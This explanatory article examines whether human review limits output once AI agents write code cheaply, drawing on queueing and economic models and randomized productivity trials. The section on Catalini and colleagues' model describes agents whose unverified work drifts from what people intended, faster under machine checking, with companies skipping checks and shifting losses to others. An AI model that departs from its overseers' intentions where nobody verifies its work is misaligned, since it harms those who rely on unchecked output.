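# Human review as the bottleneck when AI output is cheap

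## What review does and what the bottleneck claim says

In human review, a person checks a piece of work before anyone relies on it. Editors review articles, referees review mathematical proofs, and programmers review one another's code. AI systems can now draft all of these in minutes, but the people who check them read about as fast as before. Many practitioners and researchers conclude that review has become the bottleneck, the step that limits how much work gets finished.

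Most of the evidence comes from software, where developers log almost every step of their work and coding agents (AI systems that edit files, run tools and submit changes with little step-by-step direction) now write a large share of the code. The claim is easiest to understand if we follow a single change to a program.

### From request to release

Suppose a company sells accounting software, and a customer asks for invoices in a second currency. The company keeps its code in a repository, a shared project folder that also stores the history of every file. A developer opens a branch, which GitHub, a company that hosts repositories, defines as a parallel version of the code. Her work there doesn't affect the live version. She writes the feature and saves it in commits, each of which records a change to one or more files, with its author and time.

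When she thinks the work is ready, she opens a pull request, which asks for her change to be reviewed and added to the shared code. A continuous integration system usually then builds the program and runs its tests automatically. A colleague opens the diff, which shows the lines she added and removed, and either approves it or comments and asks for changes. They may go back and forth several times. After approval, she merges the branch into the shared code, and the company later releases a new version to its customers. If the feature turns out to be broken, the team can revert it with another change that undoes the merge. A fault that passes review and reaches users is called an escaped defect.

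Waiting time runs from the pull request until a reviewer starts, and active review time runs from then until approval. Both differ from the time a reviewer spends reading. A change can wait two days for a ten-minute review, and active review time includes the hours the author spends making corrections.

Companies differ in how much approval they require for a code change, and Google requires a lot. Another engineer must confirm that the code does what its author claims and that other people can understand it, an owner of that part of the codebase must accept it, and someone trained in the programming language's house style must approve it. One person often gives all three approvals, and an author who owns the code and has the style training needs only the other engineer's approval. Google applies the rule to almost every change, however small, and concedes that this slows new code down.

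Code review used to take even more work. In 1976, Fagan at IBM set out a formal inspection process with planning, preparation, a group meeting to go through the code line by line, rework and follow-up. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes the modern version as informal, lightweight and asynchronous, meaning that the author and reviewer don't have to work on it at the same time.

### What review is for

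Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft about why they review code, and 44% of each group ranked finding defects as the top reason. They then sorted 570 review comments by subject. Only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% proposed improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines. Counting comments is a crude measure, since one that stops a serious fault may be worth more than fifty about naming. Still, far fewer comments concerned defects than the survey answers would suggest.

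Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap to how well reviewers understand the change. Reviewers told them that most of the time goes into working out what a change does and why, and survey respondents said that finding defects requires more understanding than any other purpose of review. About 91% said they take longer to review files they don't know, though a reviewer without that background can still comment on formatting.

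Review also tests design and intent. In the invoice example, a colleague might ask whether the program should convert at the exchange rate on the day of the invoice or on the day of payment. She might also ask why exchange rates sit inside the invoicing code when the payroll team will need them next year. Neither question is about a bug in the ordinary sense. Google ranks comprehension above correctness among the benefits it sees in review, because people will read a piece of code many more times than they write it.

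Code review also spreads knowledge, since reviewers learn about parts of the system they did not build and authors learn from reviewers' comments. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding that 27.41% of pull requests in open-source projects contain educational guidance, and warns that this teaching may fade if reviewers ask an AI assistant instead of the author.

Review also makes a second person answerable for a change, because approving it puts their name to it. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), engineers described responsibility for quality as shared among peers, a kind of social contract. When an AI system did the reviewing, they felt answerable only to their own professional standards.

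How far these purposes need a human is in dispute. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, lists the goals of review as finding defects, enforcing style, transferring knowledge and keeping the team aware of the code, and argues that agents can serve all of them more cheaply than people can. The list omits answerability, but Monperrus allows for it as an exception, keeping human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility. Even this case for ending routine human review would keep some human review, so the dispute is about how much to keep.

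### Why review used to keep pace

The software engineer Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Code Review* that review kept pace with writing by a happy accident, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. At Google, review kept pace comfortably before coding agents arrived. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, found that the median developer there wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four. The median change modified 24 lines, and the whole review process took a median of under four hours.

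Another reason was that authors and reviewers were the same people, so a company that hired another developer gained a writer and, once that developer had spent some months learning the code, a reviewer. Review capacity, the amount of work that the available reviewers can check to a given depth in a given time, therefore grew with output.

A coding agent breaks this link. It can produce a thousand lines in a few minutes, about as many as forty of those median Google changes, without adding a human reader. If the developer who instructed the agent reads the result before submitting it, she becomes its first reviewer, so a person still does the checking, only earlier.

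Each line may also take longer to check. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and built from them a causal account of how agents affect review. In this account, a reviewer can ask a human programmer why she wrote the code as she did, but when an agent wrote it, perhaps no human ever formed the intention, and the reviewer has to reconstruct one from the code. It also holds that reviewers tend to approve tidy, idiomatic code quickly, even where it hides a fault. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* adds that reviewers learn a colleague's strengths and weaknesses, while a language model's competence is uneven and varies from one attempt to the next. So far these mechanisms are only plausible. Agarwal and colleagues worked from what practitioners write about review, and they offer their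 account as propositions for others to test.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) defines the load on reviewers as the number of outputs people submit for review in a period, multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth. These two factors can grow separately. The required depth matters because a team can always make the load fit the time available by reading less carefully.

### The gap between producing and checking

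When AI makes work easy to produce, the strain on reviewers depends on how hard the work is to check, which varies enormously. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Understanding someone else's data-processing code well enough to trust it can take as long as writing it again. Other work takes longer to check than to produce. A diet of bison and broccoli can be proposed in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

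People can also reduce the work of checking by preparing in advance. Reading a program to see whether it is correct is tedious, but once somebody has written thorough tests, a computer can run them on any number of candidate programs. Mathematics has a stronger tool in proof assistants such as Lean, which accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) counts both programming with tests and formal proof among the tasks where checking takes less work than solving. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, expects this practice to spread to other knowledge work, where documents would come with a machine-verified list of their properties.

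An automated check tests only what someone built it to test, though. In the invoice example, an agent assumes that conversion should use the rate on the day of payment, and writes both the feature and its tests on that assumption. The tests all pass, but if the customer needed the rate on the invoice date, every foreign invoice is wrong, and rerunning the tests won't reveal it. Lean has a similar limit. It verifies that a proof proves the formal statement it was given, but a person still has to judge whether that statement expresses the theorem the mathematician had in mind.

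If someone points to a line and explains how it fails, a reviewer can usually confirm the fault quickly, but to confirm that a thousand lines contain no serious fault, she has to consider every way they might go wrong. Approving a change is closer to the second, harder task, which is why a reviewer can spend an hour on a change, find nothing, and still feel unsure.

The bottleneck claim should therefore hold only for work that has no easy automated check, or for the part of the work that such a check doesn't cover. Where a computer can check everything that matters, human review should not limit output. If it still appeared to, the more likely cause would be a company rule requiring a signature.

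### Three predictions

In its strong form, the claim is that human review has become the binding constraint, meaning that its capacity sets total output and speeding up any other step adds little. Monperrus states it in almost these words for organisations that let agents write but still require people to approve the work. In this form, the claim leads to predictions that evidence could contradict.

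1. Output at the first step rises much more than finished output. A team that adopts agents should write far more code and open many more pull requests, while the working features that reach users increase only a little. If releases rise in step with pull requests, review is not holding them back.
2. Waiting or effort accumulates at review. Pull requests should sit longer before anyone looks at them, or reviewers should spend more of their week reading. If the same reviewers clear the larger volume in the same hours, to the same depth and with no longer waits, the claim is wrong for that team.
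3. Adding review capacity raises output more than adding generation does. An extra reviewer, or a tool that halves the time needed to check a change properly, should get more finished than another batch of agents would. If more agents alone deliver more finished work than more reviewing does, the constraint lies elsewhere.

Taken alone, a gap between code written and features shipped is the weakest of this evidence, because it could appear even when review runs smoothly. The extra code might be worth little, or the delay might come from testing on real hardware, a monthly release date, or managers who cannot decide what to build next.

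Waiting times can also hide a bottleneck, because reviewers under pressure may skim, which keeps the queue short but makes the checking less thorough. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where merged pull requests per engineer roughly doubled, as did the number each reviewer handled, while a growing share of human approvals came without a comment. Someone who looked only at merged changes there would see no bottleneck. A fair test has to hold the depth of review fixed, or at least measure it. It also has to allow for the possibility that some of the earlier depth was unnecessary. If reviewers read less and no more defects escape, the team has found spare capacity, and defenders of the bottleneck claim should not count the lighter review as a hidden harm.

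The comparison between more reviewing and more generation comes closest to what "binding" means, but it is the hardest to run, since few companies will randomly assign extra reviewers to some teams and extra agents to others. It also leaves open how to add review capacity. A company might train more reviewers, require smaller changes, or have machines do part of the checking. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of machine review in tokens, the units of text by which AI providers bill. A company can add tokens faster than human reviewers, because new hires don't already know its code.

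People often confuse the bottleneck claim with the weaker claim that review is tiresome. The weaker claim is almost certainly true, and it predates coding agents. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that developers would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on review. It also cites a 2016 study of 911 developers at Microsoft, whose main complaints were slow feedback, oversized changes and trouble understanding why a change was needed. These findings don't show what limits output, because a team can loathe reviewing and still clear its queue every day.

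Dislike of the work bears on the strong claim because it could reduce review capacity, which is already short. Agarwal and colleagues propose that a heavier load lowers reviewers' motivation, and that less motivated reviewers read less deeply. Testing this would require following the same reviewers as their load rises and recording what they miss, since a survey of how they feel about the work would not measure that.

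## The arithmetic of a fixed checking step

Suppose a team gets agents that write code almost instantly, but its people can still check only as much in a day as before. Simple models from computing, queueing theory and economics show how this affects the time one job takes, the wait before review and total output. The results depend less on the agents' speed than on what people do with the hours they save.

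### One faster step

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that can run side by side. The same reasoning, now known as Amdahl's law, applies to any job whose steps follow one another. If one step takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

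Suppose a feature needs ten hours of work, three for writing the code and seven for everything else. An agent that writes code ten times as fast cuts the three hours to 18 minutes and the total to 7.3 hours, an overall speed-up of 1.37 times. An infinitely fast agent saves only another 18 minutes, cutting the total to seven hours, an overall speed-up of 1/0.7, or about 1.43 times.

Suppose two of the seven remaining hours are review. Halving review time would have saved one hour in ten before the agent was introduced, and afterwards it saves one in seven. Faster writing therefore increases the share of total time that faster review saves. It does so equally for time saved in the other five hours, which might go to testing or finding out what the customer wants, so Amdahl's law alone gives no reason to single out review.

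The law also assumes that the other steps take as long as before. If the agent's code is harder to check and review grows from two hours to five, the total is back at ten hours and the team saves no time.

A less obvious assumption is that somebody can use the time saved. A developer who does every step herself spends the three hours she saves on the other steps and finishes 1.43 features in the time one used to take. If separate reviewers do the checking and were already busy all day, the team finishes no more features than before.

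### Waiting for a reviewer

Amdahl's law has no queue in it. Every step starts as soon as the last one ends, whereas real changes arrive in bunches and wait for each other. The simplest queueing model assumes that changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, and that the reviewers can handle μ a day, with some reviews much longer than others. The average time from submission to the end of the review is then

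1 / (μ − λ)

With a capacity of ten reviews a day and eight arrivals, a change spends half a day in the system, most of it waiting. At nine arrivals it spends a full day, at 9.5 two days, and at 9.9 ten days. A 19% rise in arrivals, from 8 to 9.5, therefore quadruples the time a change spends in the system. This happens because reviewers cannot save unused time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon, and the closer they are to full load, the less spare capacity they have to clear a backlog once it forms. Above ten arrivals a day the formula no longer applies, because the queue keeps growing. At twelve arrivals it grows by two changes a day, or 40 in a month of 20 working days.

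The steepness works in both directions, so a team that looks hopelessly behind may need only a little more reviewing. If the developers who now save time on writing do two more reviews a day between them, capacity rises to twelve a day, and the time at 9.5 arrivals a day falls from two days to 0.4.

Agents also change how long each task occupies people, and how predictably. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula, in which the average wait before anyone starts is the product of three factors:

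- ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use
- (1 + c²)/2, where c² measures how much task times vary (the variance divided by the square of the mean)
- the average time a task takes

When c² equals 1, adding the time for the task itself gives the simpler formula again. The middle factor matters because one very long task delays everything behind it. In the worked example, a task takes a person an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking each draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that gets past the check and later takes about 2.3 hours on average to rework. The average human time per task falls to 0.85 hours, while c² rises from 0.10 to 1.25.

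Whether that shortens the queue depends on how busy the team already was. If tasks arrive at 50% of the rate the team could handle by hand, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes with AI. At 90%, AI cuts the wait from about five hours to about three. The two waits are equal at about 76%. Bartolucci and Vivo use the term "variance wedge" for the case where tasks take less time but wait longer, which a company would miss if it measured only the average time per task. At 50%, though, the shorter task time almost exactly offsets the longer wait, so the total time hardly changes.

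Fast drafting alone is not enough to help a team that is already overloaded. AI stops the queue from growing only if review plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task by hand, and if enough tasks go through AI. Suppose 1.1 tasks arrive every hour at a team that can do one an hour manually. With the figures above, at least 61% of tasks must go through AI to stop the queue from growing. At 1.2 tasks an hour, the queue grows even if every task goes through AI, because each hour's tasks then require 1.02 hours of human work.

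### Output when human effort stays the same

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At zero, a team needs code and checking in fixed proportions, and extra code without extra checking adds nothing. At one or above, enough extra code can raise output without limit even if checking never grows. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, model software production as a chain of stages, from lines of code up to releases, and give each stage after the first the same kind of production function:

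Y = [a·X^r + (1 − a)·H^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is the output of the stage, X is the input from the stage below, H is the effort at this stage, a is the weight on X, and σ is the elasticity. We measure X and H relative to their present levels, so X, H and Y all start at 1.

With an elasticity of 0.25, which Demirer and colleagues fitted to data on GitHub developers, r is −3. If code and human effort have equal weights of 0.5 and human effort stays at 1, X^−3 shrinks to zero as code grows without limit. Output then approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so unlimited code raises output by only 26%. Doubling the code provides most of that gain, raising output by 21%.

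The result is very sensitive to the elasticity, as the same calculation with other values makes clear:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in output from twice the code | Gain in output from unlimited code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 1 | 41% | no limit |

The rows from 0.25 to 1 are fairly close when code doubles, but they differ widely for the far larger increases that agents make possible. An estimate made while AI was adding modest amounts of code may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when it adds a hundred times as much.

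The ceiling also depends on the weight given to code. Demirer and colleagues fitted a weight of 0.75 rather than 0.5, which raises the ceiling at a single stage to 59%. But their chain has five such stages between lines of code and a release, and the gain shrinks at each. With their fitted values, a tool that did nothing but write code would raise releases by only about 9%, even if it wrote unlimited lines. The gains from an agent that also prepares the pull request pass through fewer of these stages.

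The ceiling on output depends mainly on the assumption that human effort is fixed. If developers move the time they save on writing into the later stage and double the effort there, then with equal weights and unlimited code, output rises to 2.52 times its old level, a gain of 152% instead of 26%. An AI tool that made each hour of review twice as productive would have the same effect. Demirer and colleagues call holding effort fixed a significant simplification, and adopt it because the full problem, with developers free to rearrange their time, has no tidy solution. They also allow for the case where AI output needs no human review, which removes human effort from that stage and eliminates the ceiling.

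The ceiling is an example of what economists call weak links. In Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, a product comes out right only if every task does, so its value depends on the quality of all the tasks multiplied together. If ten tasks are each done at 99% of full quality, the product reaches about 90%. Perfecting one task raises that by one percentage point, while doing one at half quality cuts it to 46%. The model is named after the defective gasket behind the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, as *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) recounts. In 2011, Charles Jones extended the idea to whole economies, where a few scarce inputs can hold back productivity everywhere else.

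More recently, Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, has applied it to AI. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, and growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such links. The gains from automating a link also continue after the initial delay is removed. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that, task by task, the productivity of capital in the United States has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. On that record, a checking task would keep getting cheaper after moving from people to machines, if it can be moved at all.

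### A theory in which checking cannot keep up

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that it mostly cannot, and that human capacity to verify will limit growth across the economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the work people do. The paper's model compares two costs for every task.

The cost to automate a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. The cost to verify the work is an expert's wage multiplied by the feedback delay (the time before anyone can tell whether the work was good) and divided by the expert's experience. The delay can be milliseconds for a compiler error or years for a venture investment. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay as a cost, even if reading the work takes an hour, because the person who approved it stays responsible until the result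 is known. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how things will turn out. But experts also charge more, and if their wages rise faster than their efficiency, checking by the best people costs more overall.

An agent takes over a task when automating it costs less than a worker's wage. People check the result when verifying it costs less than the budget for checking. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. If agents can do 80 of 100 tasks and people can afford to check 50, the gap is 30 points. But if ten of those 50 are not among the agents' 80, people can check only 40 of the agents' tasks and the other 40 go unchecked, so the gap understates the problem. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is a net figure, and use the unchecked part to measure the risk.

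In the model, a company can rationally deploy work that nobody has checked. If a check costs $100 and prevents an expected loss of $300, but the company deploying the agent would bear only $60 of that loss, it skips the check and leaves others with the remaining $240. Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting harm as the volume of agents' work, multiplied by the share that nobody verifies and by the degree to which it departs from what people wanted. If agents do the equivalent of 1,000 hours of work, half of it unverified and a tenth of that misdirected, then 50 hours' worth is wrong without anyone noticing. Liability law or compulsory insurance would reduce this harm, since a company that had to bear the full $300 would pay for the check.

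Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen, partly because people become experts by doing routine work. In the simplest version of their model, the stock of experience settles at the amount of routine work and deliberate practice people do, divided by the rate at which skills fade. If agents take half the routine work and nobody adds practice, experience eventually halves, and at unchanged wages the cost of verifying every task doubles. They call this the "missing junior loop".

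### Is checking really limited by biology?

Biology plays little part in the formula, although Catalini and colleagues call the cost of verification "biologically bottlenecked". The feedback delay depends on the task, and a reviewer who thought twice as fast would not find out any sooner whether a venture investment had succeeded. Companies can also shorten many delays with tests, logs and better monitoring, as Catalini and colleagues recommend. They also accept that some difficult work is easy to verify, such as protein structures and mathematical proofs.

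A deeper problem is how the paper defines verification. Once a check becomes measurable, for example as an automated test, the paper counts it as execution, which agents do. Verification then covers only what machines cannot yet check, so it is unsurprising that people remain the bottleneck there. The claim that could turn out false is that this remaining work shrinks more slowly than agents' output grows. The model gets that result by assuming, plausibly but without measurement, that computing power keeps growing while human experience does not.

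A limited number of experts also don't have to read everything. If a reviewer checks 300 outputs chosen at random and finds no faults, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the whole batch are faulty, whether the batch holds 30,000 outputs or three million. Catalini and colleagues agree that sampling is inevitable, but treat it as a retreat from full checking. For many purposes it would be good enough. It fails where a single error is disastrous, because a batch of three million could still contain nearly 30,000 faulty outputs, and the sample doesn't show which ones they are.

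The model by Catalini and colleagues also allows AI to check AI, in which case the cost of verification falls along with the cost of computing. To keep human review as the bottleneck, they add a penalty for machine checking. Because a checker that resembles the agent shares its blind spots, agents in the model drift from human intentions much faster under machine checking than under human checking. The worry is reasonable, but they assume the size of the penalty and do not estimate it. If the penalty is small, most of the argument for a lasting human bottleneck disappears. Its actual size has to be measured, and it surely differs between a proof checker and a second copy of the same language model.

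The strongest objection is that a severe shortage of checking would end itself, by making checking valuable enough to automate. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines bottleneck work as work that must either expand or become infinitely valuable if output is to grow without limit. He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work at some finite cost, and that computing power keeps growing. It follows that machines will take over all bottleneck work, even work they are badly suited to at first. Suppose matching an hour of expert review takes $10,000 of computing, and the expert charges $200. Nobody would automate the review at those prices. But if review limits output, another hour of it becomes more valuable as unchecked work accumulates, and once that value passes $10,000, machines take over the review.

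Catalini and colleagues reply that Restrepo leaves out trust. A machine may be able to check the work, but people still need to know whether to rely on its check. This is a real difficulty, but it also applies to human reviewers. A manager can't observe an expert's reasoning directly, so relies on the expert's record. Catalini and colleagues don't explain why a machine could never build such a record, at least for work whose results become known within a reasonable time.

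A more robust reply is that Restrepo's conclusion holds only if every essential task can be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) keeps his framework but assumes that at least one essential physical task cannot be automated at any price. Human labour then remains necessary however much computing there is. A law requiring a person to read and understand each decision would have a similar effect, but one requiring only a signature would not, because signing takes seconds.

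Restrepo's argument concerns the long run and gives no dates. A company planning its next quarter can reasonably treat its review capacity as nearly fixed, but an economist forecasting the next twenty years cannot. Catalini and colleagues' argument is much stronger over a quarter than over twenty years.

### When more arrives than people can check

Growth rates determine when reviewers become overloaded and whether the overload lasts. *Flow-by-Flow* analyzes the case where the load on reviewers grows by a constant percentage each year while hiring adds a constant number of reviewers. Load eventually exceeds capacity, however large the initial slack. At 30% annual growth, with no other hiring, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by only 11.4 years. If capacity also compounds, at least as fast as load, load never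 overtakes it. The analysis is meant for places like patent offices and journals, where anybody may submit. A company decides how many agents to run, so its overload is partly its own choice.

The team described earlier can review ten changes a day and now receives twelve. Only four things can happen to the two extra changes each day, although a team may combine them.

Letting the work wait is a sensible response to a surge that will pass. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, a jump that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. No office can nearly triple its number of examiners in a month. If the excess is permanent, waiting only puts off the decision, since the backlog grows until authors give up or the work goes out of date.

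Reviewers can check less deeply. To get through twelve changes in the time they had for ten, they must cut the time for each by a sixth, and by somewhat more if the queue is to stay short. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be reasonable, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In their model, a reviewer looks only at drafts whose apparent risk of error exceeds a threshold, which rises with congestion. In one example, making risky drafts more common raises the threshold from 11% to 33%, so a draft with a 30% chance of being wrong is now accepted unread. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence of a similar effect at patent offices. When a promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

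Machines can do some of the checking. The team needs them to take over a little more than two reviews a day, or a sixth of the work in every review. A company may plan this, but overloaded reviewers may also hand work to machines on their own initiative. *Flow-by-Flow* reports an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI.

Finally, the team can refuse work. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. The limit is crude, but a rule that turned away only bad papers would require someone to read the papers first, which takes the time the rule is supposed to save. *Flow-by-Flow* therefore proposes rationing by features that a program can count, such as the number of claims in a patent application. Such a rule takes reviewers almost no time to apply, but it holds back applications with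 many claims regardless of their quality.

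## What randomized trials show about a single developer

The models above are based on the assumption that AI makes writing code much faster. Randomized trials test this by randomly assigning which developers may use AI, or on which tasks they may use it. This spreads keen users and easy tasks roughly evenly between the groups with and without AI, so AI is the most likely cause of any large difference between them.

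The trials have found effects in opposite directions. In the best-known one, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, while others found gains of a fifth to a quarter. Nearly all of them measure only the work of the developer who writes the code, not that of the colleague who reviews it.

### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found the slowdown. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project, and the project was about ten years old with more than 1.1 million lines of code.

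Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After that, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed for each task. This order matters because developers with AI might otherwise look more productive just by splitting the same work into more pieces. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could still choose not to use it. Those who used it mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

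Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate is adjusted for that difference.

The 19% was measured with models that are now several generations old, but the trial's screen recordings are still useful because they show how developers spent their time when they had to check AI output themselves.

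### How much of the slowdown was checking?

Becker and colleagues labelled the recordings in steps of about ten seconds and got 74 usable ones, 44 of them from tasks with AI. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent that time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and were idle somewhat more. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting about 4%.

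The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then reverted everything and wrote the solution by hand.

Consider a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and therefore 119 with AI. Reviewing and cleaning up take 9% of that time, or about 11 minutes. Without that work, the task would still take 108 minutes, 8% longer than by hand, so checking could explain only a little over half of the slowdown.

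This is a rough estimate from a small set of recordings. It probably understates the time developers lost to unreliable output, because time spent writing a new prompt after rejecting a suggestion was labeled as prompting, and time spent running the AI's code to see whether it worked was labeled as testing.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five: unreliable output, developers' overoptimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, and knowledge that nobody had written down. For example, a maintainer may know that an odd-looking line has to stay because an old version of the program depends on it, but AI may remove the line because that reason isn't in the model's input. These developers were probably unusually good at catching such mistakes. They were also unusually fast at writing the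 code themselves, which left AI little time to save.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%, so they misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points. Experts were no more accurate, with economists predicting a 39% reduction in time and machine-learning researchers 38%.

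The developers' forecasts of how long individual tasks would take were fairly good, though, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. They were better at judging which tasks suited AI than at judging whether it saved time overall. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may be part of why 69% kept using Cursor after the study.

Outside a trial, people can also overstate their gains because AI changes what they choose to do. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value. Suppose a researcher spends one hour using AI to build a data dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. She can truthfully say that she worked ten times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth as much to her as two hours of her usual work, she has only doubled the value of that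 hour.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about the speed and value of their work with AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. The sample was far from representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. The choice of tasks can't explain the error in the 2025 trial, because developers listed their tasks before random assignment.

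Developers may overestimate how much more they write with AI, which affects the bottleneck claim because people often base it on how fast writing now feels. If developers believe they write three times as much and the company releases only a little more, part of the gap may come from their overestimate rather than from review.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began another trial in August 2025, when many open-source developers were taking up coding agents. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had taken part in the earlier trial took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

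METR reports the two estimates as −18% and −4%, where a minus sign means the work took less time. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) criticises posts that presented the first figure as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

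This can greatly distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves two hours in ten, or 20%. If she holds back three of the four tasks where AI helps, the trial includes only seven tasks, and AI saves half an hour in seven, or about 7%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the gain, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, though it calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, fits this reading. It estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, the kind they were most likely to hold back.

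Agents also made it harder to measure the time developers spend on each task, because a developer may start an agent on one task and work on another until the agent finishes.

METR has since tried a design in which everyone gets AI, so nobody needs to refuse to take part. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to make a script for training a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the progress from one model to the next, not the gain over working without AI. A computer could also score the task by the script's running time, so the study provides little evidence about work that a colleague has to judge.

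METR also studied how AI affects real research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Studies that found gains

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) pooled the largest trials, which involved 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. A random subset got GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed. Access to Copilot raised the number of completed tasks, counted as pull requests, by 26%.

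The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Results varied between the experiments. MIT Sloan reports that the companies designed and ran the experiments, and that less experienced developers gained more.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 96 engineers at Google were given the same task in the summer of 2024. Starting from an unfamiliar change of ten files and 474 lines, they had to build a service that logged messages from an imaginary product. Half could use three AI features that completed, adapted or wrote code. Those with AI took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for the others.

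After adjusting for seniority and how much the engineers usually coded, Paradis and colleagues estimated a time saving of 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more. The task counted as finished when all the tests passed, so nobody had to decide whether the code was good enough for Google to keep.

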